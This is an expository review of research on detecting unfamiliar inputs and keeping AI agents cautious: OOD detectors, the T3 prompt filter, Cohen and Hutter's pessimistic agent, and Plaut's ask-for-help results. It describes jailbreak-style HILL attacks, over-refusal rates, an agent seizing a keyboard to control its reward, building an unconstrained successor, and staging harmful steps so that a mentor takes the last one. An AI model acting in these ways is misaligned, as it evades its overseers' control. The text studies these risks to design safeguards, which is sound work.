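Many detectors rely on a classifier, a neural network trained to sort inputs into known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the two main families of these detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A feature-based detector takes the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer and measures how far they lie from those of the training images. An uncertainty-based detector measures how uncertain the network's classification is. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

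Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it sorted with 95% accuracy. They then gave it photos of dogs, a class it had never seen, and tested whether a feature-based detector could tell that the dogs were new. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of new inputs a detector catches against the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one (ties count as half). A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so the detector was almost useless on dogs. This happened because fur and ears separate cats from trucks very well,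 and training did not require the network to learn anything that separates cats from dogs.

A larger network with more varied training learns more features, which improves detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues measured the best that any feature-based method could do by training a separate classifier on both the familiar and the new images. Even with a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a hard set of new classes. Real detectors do worse because they lack information about which features to use. Picking the most informative features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but required seeing the new images first. The best features for one collection of new images were also worse for others.

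Uncertainty fails for a different reason, which is that it isn't the same as novelty. The classifier will be unsure how to label an ordinary photo of a desk with a lamp, a mug and a keyboard. Uncertainty did about as well as chance at identifying photos of striped textures as new, though they belonged to none of the training classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images, and on average the uncertainty-based methods let through more than 60% of the new ones.

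Several fixes help only partly. One is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, because they resemble cups, but it couldn't reliably assign hamsters and mice to it.

### Learning only what is safe

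The most optimistic results come from text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built T3, a filter that learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ. They argue that filters trained on known attacks always lag behind attackers, who can get past them with a new kind of prompt. T3 is trained without any harmful examples. In the main tests, it learned from about 40,000 ordinary prompts in public collections of instructions for chatbots.

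Three embedding models convert each prompt into lists of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each list, T3 computes four measures of how close the prompt is to others. Two of them compare it with the safe collection, for example by checking whether it is as close to some safe prompt as that safe prompt's own neighbours are. The other two check how many safe prompts fall within a neighbourhood of the new prompt, whose size depends on the other prompts in the same test batch. This gives twelve numbers per prompt. A statistical model learns their normal range for safe prompts, and T3 flags prompts that fall outside it. Without the two batch measures, the error rate in four tests rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. This matters for a system that has to judge one message at a time, because it has no batch to use.

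Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 had false-positive rates of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. They compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for what they call the best baseline, a safety classifier named DuoGuard. But their results also show lower rates than DuoGuard's for the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores the toxicity of text, at 51.7% and 10.7%. T3's rates are lower than Perspective's on both collections, but on Davidson the difference is about a factor of three, compared with eighteen for DuoGuard.

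Ganguly and colleagues define these rates as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. The numbers fit the more common convention better, in which the filter passes 95% of safe prompts and the rate is the share of harmful ones it misses. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the rate was 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 attacks but not a whole number of the 250 safe prompts. Another rate, 22.17%, is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts in its test but not a whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

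A lower score is better on either reading, so the comparisons still hold. But if the common convention applies, every test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same as the imaginary detector that flagged about 530 actions for each real harm. T3's 2.0% on OffensEval would then mean it catches 98% of the offensive posts.

The table shows the rates on a wider range of tests, using whichever of T3's two versions did better.

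| Test | What T3 should flag | T3 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social-media posts | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments | Toxic reader comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | Requests for harmful help | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
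| HarmBench | Requests for harmful help | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest | Short, plainly worded questions | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 is excellent at detecting social-media abuse but weak at detecting some harmful requests that read like ordinary ones. On XSTest, if it flags 5% of safe prompts, it catches only about 19% of harmful ones. A flag would then multiply the odds that a prompt is harmful by about four, compared with about twenty on OffensEval.

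### Harmful, or merely unusual?

That pattern makes it unclear what T3 detects. In the main tests, the safe prompts came from the same collections that T3 had learned from, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere, often Twitter. A filter that had learned only to recognize instructions to a chatbot would flag every tweet, even a harmless one. It would still score very well, because the tests contain no harmless tweets.

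The tests in other languages have a similar gap. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 learned only from English text and then caught harmful prompts in more than a dozen languages with almost no loss of accuracy. They take this as evidence that harmful text has the same detectable features in every language. But they drew the safe test prompts from their own safe collection, not from harmless prompts in the language under test, so a filter that flagged everything in German would appear to detect harmful German prompts just as well.

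Ganguly and colleagues sometimes count unusual prompts as harmful. They define the prompts to catch as adversarial prompts, toxic content or "off-topic queries". In a test on the WildGuardMix collection, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or was adversarial in form, so harmless prompts in an adversarial style also counted. They also describe a filter that treats maths problems as safe and has to flag philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly every method does this almost perfectly. Flagging a recipe is useful for keeping a maths tutor on topic, even though the recipe isn't dangerous.

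The best evidence for T3 is a test on HILL attacks, which rewrite harmful requests as innocent-sounding student questions. These attacks should look typical, but T3 separated them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that the way the attacks express their purpose is still unusual. They may be right, but the test included only 46 attacks, all from one method, and no harmless student questions in the same style.

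Their test of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look dangerous, is more relevant to the question. It uses OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that tend to trigger refusals, along with toxic prompts that a filter should catch. T3's over-refusal rate was 22.2%, lower than DuoGuard's 43.5% and PolyGuard's 53.2% but higher than Llama Guard's 14.8%.

So T3 can separate alarming but harmless prompts from toxic ones fairly well. But it first learned from 3,500 of those alarming, harmless prompts, so that kind of prompt was no longer new to it when the test began. The test therefore doesn't measure how many of them T3 would flag after learning only from everyday prompts. A filter is in that position when it receives a new kind of harmless request. The result does suggest that collecting harmless cases of the kind that cause false alarms, and adding them to the reference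 data, would help.

That remedy depends on what goes into the collection. When Ganguly and colleagues used a set of chatbot replies that already contained profanity as the "safe" examples, no method did much better than chance at spotting the rejected replies. The choice of embedding model matters too. With a larger one and the same idea of typicality, T3's rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 31% for the better of its two versions.

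*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows how much an image detector can gain by recognising where its data came from. The study looked at detectors that, unlike T3, learn partly from examples of OOD data. Researchers usually test such a detector on new images from the OOD collection it learned from, but Lee and Kang also used a collection the detector had never seen.

A simple linear detector fitted to the features of classifiers for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes, had an average AUROC of 0.945 when tested in the usual way. On unseen collections its AUROC fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a fixed formula that was not trained on OOD data. On ImageNet, a larger set of photos, the detector fell from 0.989 to 0.917, against 0.891 for the fixed formula, so about three quarters of its apparent gain disappeared.

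Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Each OOD collection is displaced from the familiar images in some direction, and a detector that learns from a collection learns its direction. If a different collection lies at an angle θ to the direction the detector learned, the detector loses an amount of separation equal to

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the new collection's displacement. When the angle is zero, nothing is lost. This prediction ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.973. The angles were much smaller for detectors that couldn't see which class an image resembled, and those detectors lost much less. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection cost practically nothing either.

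Lee and Kang tested only two image benchmarks and two kinds of fitted detector, and T3 isn't trained on harmful data, so their figures don't apply to it. But T3's tests could have the same weakness in reverse, if T3 identifies safe prompts by the collections they came from. An easy check would be to run T3 on harmless tweets, harmless German prompts and harmless questions from chemistry students, and count how many it flags.

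Until then, T3 is good evidence that a system can recognise text unlike its reference data, and weaker evidence that it can recognise harm. For the office assistant, a few features chosen with harm in mind may work better than a general sense of what is typical. The test could check whether the recipient is new, whether the payment is larger than any before it, and whether the assistant has used the tool before. None of these features requires a list of bad outcomes, but each reflects a view about where trouble comes from. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this choice of features by defining the events that matter according to how hard they are to compute.

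## Can an agent be proved to avoid unprecedented events?

Cohen and Hutter proved that an idealised agent can, with high probability, avoid causing unprecedented events, even if nobody tells it which events to avoid. For any event within certain limits of complexity, setting the agent's level of caution high enough makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event, though its mentor might. Nobody could run this agent on a realistic task, and a level of caution high enough to make it safe might also make it nearly useless.

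### The worst plausible world

The agent starts with a list of *world-models*. Each one takes the history so far and the next action, and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. Each model ν has a prior weight w(ν), the probability the agent assigns to it before seeing any data, and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the posterior.

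An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over all the models. This one ranks them by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It judges each policy by whichever of those models makes it look worst, and follows the policy with the best worst case:

π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π

Here M^β is the set of models the agent kept. V_ν^π is the value of policy π in model ν, meaning the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Values run from 0 to 1.

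Suppose the office assistant from earlier has three models of what happens if it tells a client's customers about an unpaid bill.

| World-model | Weight | Value of telling the customers | Value of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Shaming works very well | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: Clients are slow to pay, but shaming helps | 8% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C: After any shaming, the reward is zero for ever | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

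Averaging gives about 0.87 for shaming the client by telling the customers and 0.59 for sending the reminder, so an ordinary Bayesian assistant tells the customers. With β = 0.95, the set needs only models A and B, and telling the customers still has the better worst case, 0.7 against 0.5. With β = 0.99, the set must also include C, which lowers the worst case for telling the customers to zero, so the assistant sends the reminder.

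Nobody at the firm has ever shamed a client, so there is no evidence for or against model C, and it stays at 2%.

### When the mentor takes over

Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so it learns new behaviour from a mentor. It keeps a second posterior over *mentor-models*, which are policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the expected reward of following that policy in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor.

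The random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the mentor's value is 0.8 and the agent's own is 0.5, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. If the gap narrows to 0.02, the chance falls to 1%.

The agent also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero. This can happen even if no single model assigns zero to every policy, because one model may assign zero to sending emails, another to making phone calls, and a third to waiting. To stop it from happening forever, the designers must keep real rewards above some small positive number, so that zero rewards occur only in the agent's models. In a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen noted that breaking this rule would undermine only the performance results, not the safety results.

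### The theorem

Here h_{<t} is the record of actions, observations and rewards before step t, and a_t is the action at step t. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and it happens at step t if h_{<t}a_t belongs to E.

The main safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, concerns the agent's whole lifetime. With a probability of at least

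1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

every step satisfies the following condition: if E has not happened before, then either E does not happen now, or the mentor chose the action. The symbol μ stands for the true world-model, and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E is the prior weight of an altered version of the true model, described below, divided by w(μ). It is positive but can be extremely small. As β approaches 1, the bound approaches certainty.

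The designers would need an upper limit on how hard E is to compute, but they wouldn't have to define E for the agent. One event that Cohen hoped to cover is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

### A copy of the world with a trap in it

The proof uses a model like C in the table. For any event E, let μ_E be a model that matches the true world μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent's list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. Running μ_E requires only a program for μ and a check at each step for whether E has happened, so if the check takes little enough time and memory, μ_E is on the list too.

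Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c_E, and no amount of data without E counts as evidence against the trap.

The true model's weight could still fall through bad luck, and μ_E would fall with it. To bound this risk, Cohen and Hutter use the fact that the reciprocal of that weight, 1/w(μ | h_{<t}), is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a hundred. Similarly, if the true model starts with a weight of 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that its weight will ever fall to 0.0001, whatever the agent does, because its reciprocal would have to grow a hundredfold.

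Suppose the weight stays above 0.0001 and c_E is 0.001, so the weight of μ_E stays above one in ten million. The models the agent leaves out of its set have a total weight below 1 − β, so if 1 − β is at most one in ten million, μ_E can't be among them. Any policy whose next action would trigger E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another policy if that policy's worst-case value is positive, and the mentor decides if there is no such policy.

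By the same reasoning, and with the same probability, any plan that includes causing E earns nothing from the point where it causes E, according to the agent's worst-case calculation. So causing E is of no use to the agent as a step towards another goal.

The trap disappears once the mentor triggers E. The next reward is positive, which is impossible under μ_E, so the weight of μ_E drops to zero and stays there. If the office manager has a bad day and sends one message shaming a client, the trap for that event is gone. Yet one harmless trial is very little evidence of safety, as discussed earlier under clean records. A second such message is a separate event with its own trap, but that trap will usually have slightly less weight because the event takes slightly longer to describe.

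### How close to 1 does β have to be?

With w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, the product c_E w(μ) is one in 100,000. Assurance of 99% then requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million, as in the proof.

Designers worry about more than one event, and a *union bound* covers several by adding up the chances of failure. For 99% assurance over 1,000 such events, each can have a failure chance of at most one in 100,000, so 1 − β must be at most one in ten billion. The proof allows a looser limit, because its only element of chance is whether the true model's weight falls too low, and that is the same for every event. If the weight stays above 0.0001, the agent's set includes the traps for all 1,000 events, so the limit on 1 − β can stay at one in ten million.

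However, no value of β below 1 covers everything. A trap with c_E = 0.001 has a prior weight of one in 100,000, and because the weights add up to 1, the list can hold at most 99,000 different traps of that size.

A c_E of 0.001 is also very generous. Ebtekar and Cohen use a common prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. Under that prior, 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits, or slightly more than one character of text. The table gives the 1 − β needed for 99% assurance in three cases.

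| Weight of the true model | Extra description needed for E | c_E | Largest allowed 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 bits | About 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 10 bits | About 0.001 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) | About 10⁻³⁰¹ | About 10⁻³⁰⁵ |

The second row reflects a suggestion from Cohen and Hutter. If the mentor stays in control for a long time at first, the true model can gain a lot of weight before the agent acts. But this can't raise c_E, because no data from before the event can distinguish μ from μ_E. A program that recognises the end of humanity probably needs far more than 125 characters. It might reuse parts of the true world-model, which already has to describe people, but nobody knows how much shorter that would make it.

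The bound also depends on how simple an event is, not how harmful. Any β that protects against one event protects at least as well against every event with a larger c_E. "A letter in a new typeface" takes far less code to recognise than "everyone is probably about to be dead", so an agent cautious enough to avoid the second will also defer to its mentor on the first and on every other simple event that has never happened before. It would even need the mentor for the first action of January 2027, because every option at that moment, including waiting, triggers the event and so has a worst-case value of zero.

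### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also proved that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as its mentor's in the long run despite its caution, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

Models that keep any weight in the long run end up predicting the agent's experience as well as the true model does, so the worst-case value of the agent's own plan approaches its real value. If the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability. It would then see enough of the mentor's behaviour to predict its results one step ahead, then two, and so on. If the mentor's advantage appeared within those steps, the agent would adopt the same behaviour. The advantage would therefore have to lie ever further in the future, where rewards count for less, until it was too small to make up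 the fixed margin. For example, if each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, everything more than 1,000 steps away makes up less than 0.005% of the total value.

This guarantee has two limits. It compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an assistant that has already lost the firm's biggest client only has to match what the manager could do without that client. It also sets no deadline, so the agent could do much worse than its mentor for any finite period. Cohen and Hutter point out that guarantees on total losses are impossible in fully general environments, because some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues later proved results about asking for help in a setting where the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states.

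Deferrals can continue forever even if their probability falls towards zero. If the probability were 1/t at step t, the mentor could expect about 14 requests in the first million steps, and more would keep coming at a slower and slower rate.

### Who takes the last step?

Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1. A coin-flipping example shows that it doesn't. At each step the agent chooses heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 3/4 on average. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

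Suppose an observer sees only the choices and wants to know whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that this observer becomes 99% certain of the bias. E would have only a small chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually with the agent in charge.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. At a high β, the mentor probably makes the choice that takes the tally past the observer's threshold. The agent's extra heads bring the tally close to the threshold, but the agent picks tails when one more heads would cross it. Eventually one of the mentor's own flips comes up heads and crosses it.

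So the theorem restricts who takes the last step towards an event, but the agent can still take most of the earlier steps. Suppose that twenty letters to one client in a month would amount to harassment. The assistant could send nineteen and leave the twentieth to a manager who hasn't been counting. In the forum post, Cohen gives a partial answer. He treats "taking an action that will eventually cause E with some minimum probability" as an event in itself, which happens as soon as the agent acts. The theorem can apply to that event too, but the event may be harder to compute than E and so fall outside the limits.

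### What the proof assumes

Those limits come from the trap model, which must check for E at every step within the time allowed for a world-model. If a model can use total time proportional to t² over its first t steps, each check can take time proportional to t. An event that takes longer to recognise has no trap model on the list, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The agent's record must also contain enough information to determine whether E has happened. In the earlier example of a reminder letter to a grieving family, the client's death might not appear in the assistant's files, in which case no program that reads only those files could recognise "a letter to a dead client".

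Another assumption is that the true world-model is on the list. Cohen and Hutter call this innocuous if the list includes every model that a computer could in principle simulate, but the safety theorem requires the world to fit within the chosen limits on time and memory. That is doubtful for a world that contains a second copy of the agent, because the agent must work through the whole list, which takes more computing power than any model on it.

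Safety may depend less than the proof suggests on the true model being on the list. Every model on the list has a copy with a trap in it, and the ratio of their weights stays fixed until E happens. If the true model is missing but another model keeps a high enough weight, that model's trapped copy will still stop the agent. But without the true model on the list, the proof no longer shows that any model will keep that much weight.

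The agent would take far too much computation to run with anything but very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by going through every possible future up to some horizon. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, planning to within 0.01 of the best value means looking 459 steps ahead. With only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, the algorithm would have to go through 10⁴⁵⁹ futures.

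### Safe enough to trust, bold enough to use

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that people underrate the basic idea of Cohen and Hutter's design. Shah thought that keeping AI systems from doing drastic things in new situations would more or less be enough to avoid the worst risks from AI, and that making the systems risk-averse is one way to do this. But Shah doubted that any method without information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI, and had the same doubt about impact measures.

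Shah also said Cohen had admitted that an agent with a safe β might end up always deferring to its mentor. Cohen's own statement was milder: it was "not clear to me how useful the agent would be" at a level of pessimism we could trust, and such an agent might never become much better than a human. Taken literally, "always" contradicts the theorem on deferral, since the probability of deferring falls to zero for any β below 1. But Cohen also expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting, and the theorem sets no limit on how many, so the agent could defer for longer than any firm would keep it running.

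The case for usefulness relies on a much lower β than the case for safety. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform a human by exploiting patterns that are 99% likely to be real, because people very often miss such patterns. That seems right, but the first worked example needed a β of 99.99999% for 99% assurance. An agent that cautious could rely only on patterns it was almost completely sure of. They also mention Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible return, an extreme form of pessimism, did more harm than good.

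A moderate β might still prevent some serious failures. Cohen's example is an agent in Oxford with two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that the reward reflects how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that it reflects which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the second is true, the highest-reward plan may be to seize the keyboard. But if the agent's set includes both hypotheses, the worst-case value of that plan is low, since seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy. This requires only that the first hypothesis be reasonably plausible, so β can be much lower than the theorem requires. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation rather than proof, and recommend taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

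### A simpler agent, and attempts at a practical one

Ebtekar and Cohen obtained a cleaner guarantee with the Golden Handcuffs agent. It averages over its models in the ordinary Bayesian way, but they allow for a loss of −L, although real rewards never fall below 0. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value drops to −1 or lower. The agent never triggers an event E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

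where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one doesn't involve the weight of the true world-model. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. It also doubles the proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety, which is L ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ) steps on average, where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay.

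The result also covers how fast the agent learns. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, its prospects are close to those of its best mentor, or better. This requires a lot of demonstration from the mentors. The proof uses a schedule in which the agent hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps at a time. With γ = 0.99, a mentor would be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. Another schedule might require less demonstration, but the proof covers only this one.

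The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, and it doesn't distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if E is an achievement beyond all the mentors, the agent can't reach it either. They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Building a successor would be an unprecedented event, so the theorem would cover it, but only if L was large enough for the program needed to recognise one.

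Two lines of work aim for methods a computer could run. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops a faster way to estimate uncertainty with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, rather than with the cube of that amount.

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, replaces the list of models with a trained adversary. The adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent low rewards, but the model must still fit the data almost as well as the best one available. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try new actions and face the consequences without affecting the real world. Pessimism makes the agent less useful, so Cohen suggests limiting it to particular questions, such as whether the agent is lying. The agent could then ignore far-fetched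 possibilities unrelated to those questions, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

Cohen argues that if the agent still turned out too cautious to be useful, that would be a graceful failure. A weak adversary would be more dangerous. In the theorem, the list includes a trap for every covered event from the start. A trained adversary has to find each trap itself, and the agent would have no reason to avoid an event whose trap the adversary missed.

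## When should an agent in unfamiliar conditions ask for help or do nothing?

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs an enormous list of possible worlds to decide when to call its mentor. A simpler rule needs only a measure of how far a situation is from familiar ones. When it is far, the agent asks for help or, if there is nobody to ask, does nothing. In three papers published between 2024 and 2026, Benjamin Plaut and several co-authors worked out what this rule can and can't achieve.

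### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it gets a point per step, and the other to a state where it gets nothing. It can never leave either state. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. The reference is usually the best possible policy or the mentor's policy. Suppose the agent takes the left-hand action with probability p and then lives for 1,000 steps. Its expected regret is 1,000(1 − p) if Heaven is on the left and 1,000p if Heaven is on the right. Whatever p is, at least one of these is 500 or more. Over a million steps, the larger would be at least 500,000, so regret in the worse case grows in proportion to time. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same argument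 with a pair of mirror-image environments.

Learning theorists normally want regret to be *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per step falls towards zero over time. Most of their guarantees assume that no error is final. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that there is always a way back. Still others, like Cohen and Hutter's, measure the agent's performance only from its current situation, so an agent can count as performing well even if an earlier error has trapped it permanently in a terrible situation.

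Under these assumptions, the standard algorithms try everything. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a similar result for agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in the long run. Unless such an agent can count on nearly maximal rewards forever, it must keep trying everything, so it eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If that event is its own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

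### Asking a mentor

An agent can solve the problem by asking a mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven, but an agent that always asks is useless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely an agent can ask and still be safe.

In each round t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and either takes an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

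∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

A regret of 0 means the agent is as safe as its mentor, while a regret of 1 means the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent certainly won't.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This is stricter than sublinear regret, which only requires the average regret per round to approach zero and can leave an agent with almost no chance of survival. For example, if the risk in each round is 1/√T, the average risk approaches zero as T grows, but so does the chance of surviving every round. With 10,000 rounds, the risk in each round is 1%, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

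The agent never sees the payoffs, because nobody can observe a probability of disaster, only whether disaster struck. It has to learn from the mentor's answers and apply them to similar situations, which requires an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most L‖x − x′‖. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L is the maximum payoff difference per unit of distance.

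Even with this assumption, an agent in general has to keep asking for help at a steady rate to stay safe. If its questions become an ever smaller share of the rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses a world in which every mistake carries only a small risk. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and we divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. Over a million rounds the agent asks 1,000 questions, which leaves at least 9,000 sections where it can only guess. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of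 avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

This works because the mentor's rule can be as complicated as the proof requires. The *VC dimension* measures how complicated a set of possible rules is. When there are two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "approve any payment below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a payment of €200 and refuses one of €100. The set of possible rules for the world with 10,000 sections has a VC dimension of 10,000, and in the proof that number grows with T.

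Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent can make both its total regret and its rate of asking for help fall to zero as T grows, if the set of rules the mentor might be following has finite VC dimension and situations don't crowd too heavily into small regions. If the set also has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the situations. The agent has to know the set of rules, but not which one is right.

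The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the rules that predicted the wrong answer, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before following a rule, it also looks for the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

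The agent always asks before taking an action that the mentor has never chosen, because that action has no precedent. The office assistant would have to ask before telling a client's customers about an unpaid bill. It would also never take an action on its own, even a good one, that the manager hadn't already taken in a similar case.

### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, even though a car that has crashed doesn't meet the same traffic as one that hasn't. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments where actions determine the next state, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the gap between how well the agent does and how well the mentor would have done on its own path from the same starting point. If the agent is stuck in Hell, its regret therefore grows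 for as long as the mentor would have been in Heaven.

The same algorithm works here. Its regret over T steps is at most about T times its total regret in the catastrophe model. Roughly, a fatal error can lose the agent at most one point for each remaining step, so if the total chance of a fatal error falls to zero, the average loss per step does too.

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for an agent that has an advisor in an environment where some actions can't be undone. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would sometimes take the same action. It can outperform its advisor and approach the best possible reward, as long as the advisor never does anything ruinous and occasionally takes the best action. But the proof assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, so the agent could eventually ask about every state.

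Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so the 2025 result depends on transferring knowledge between similar ones. If a doctor has shown a medical system what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the system can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. This reduces the number of questions, but the reduction shrinks quickly as n, the number of features needed to describe a situation, increases. The proven limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the effect, ignoring constant factors.

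| Features | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

These limits are for the worst case, and a real agent might do much better. Plaut and colleagues suggest a starting set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

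### No one to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*, so the agent cannot ask for help. It already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round it either *commits*, following that policy, or *abstains*, in which case it always earns 0 and learns nothing. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents the most familiar situation, where committing is worthwhile, and the novelty of a situation x is its distance from the origin, ‖x‖. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

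If the reward function is 1 − L‖x‖ with L = 0.5, committing yields a reward of 1 at the origin, 0 at a distance of 2, −4 at a distance of 10, and −499 at a distance of 1,000.

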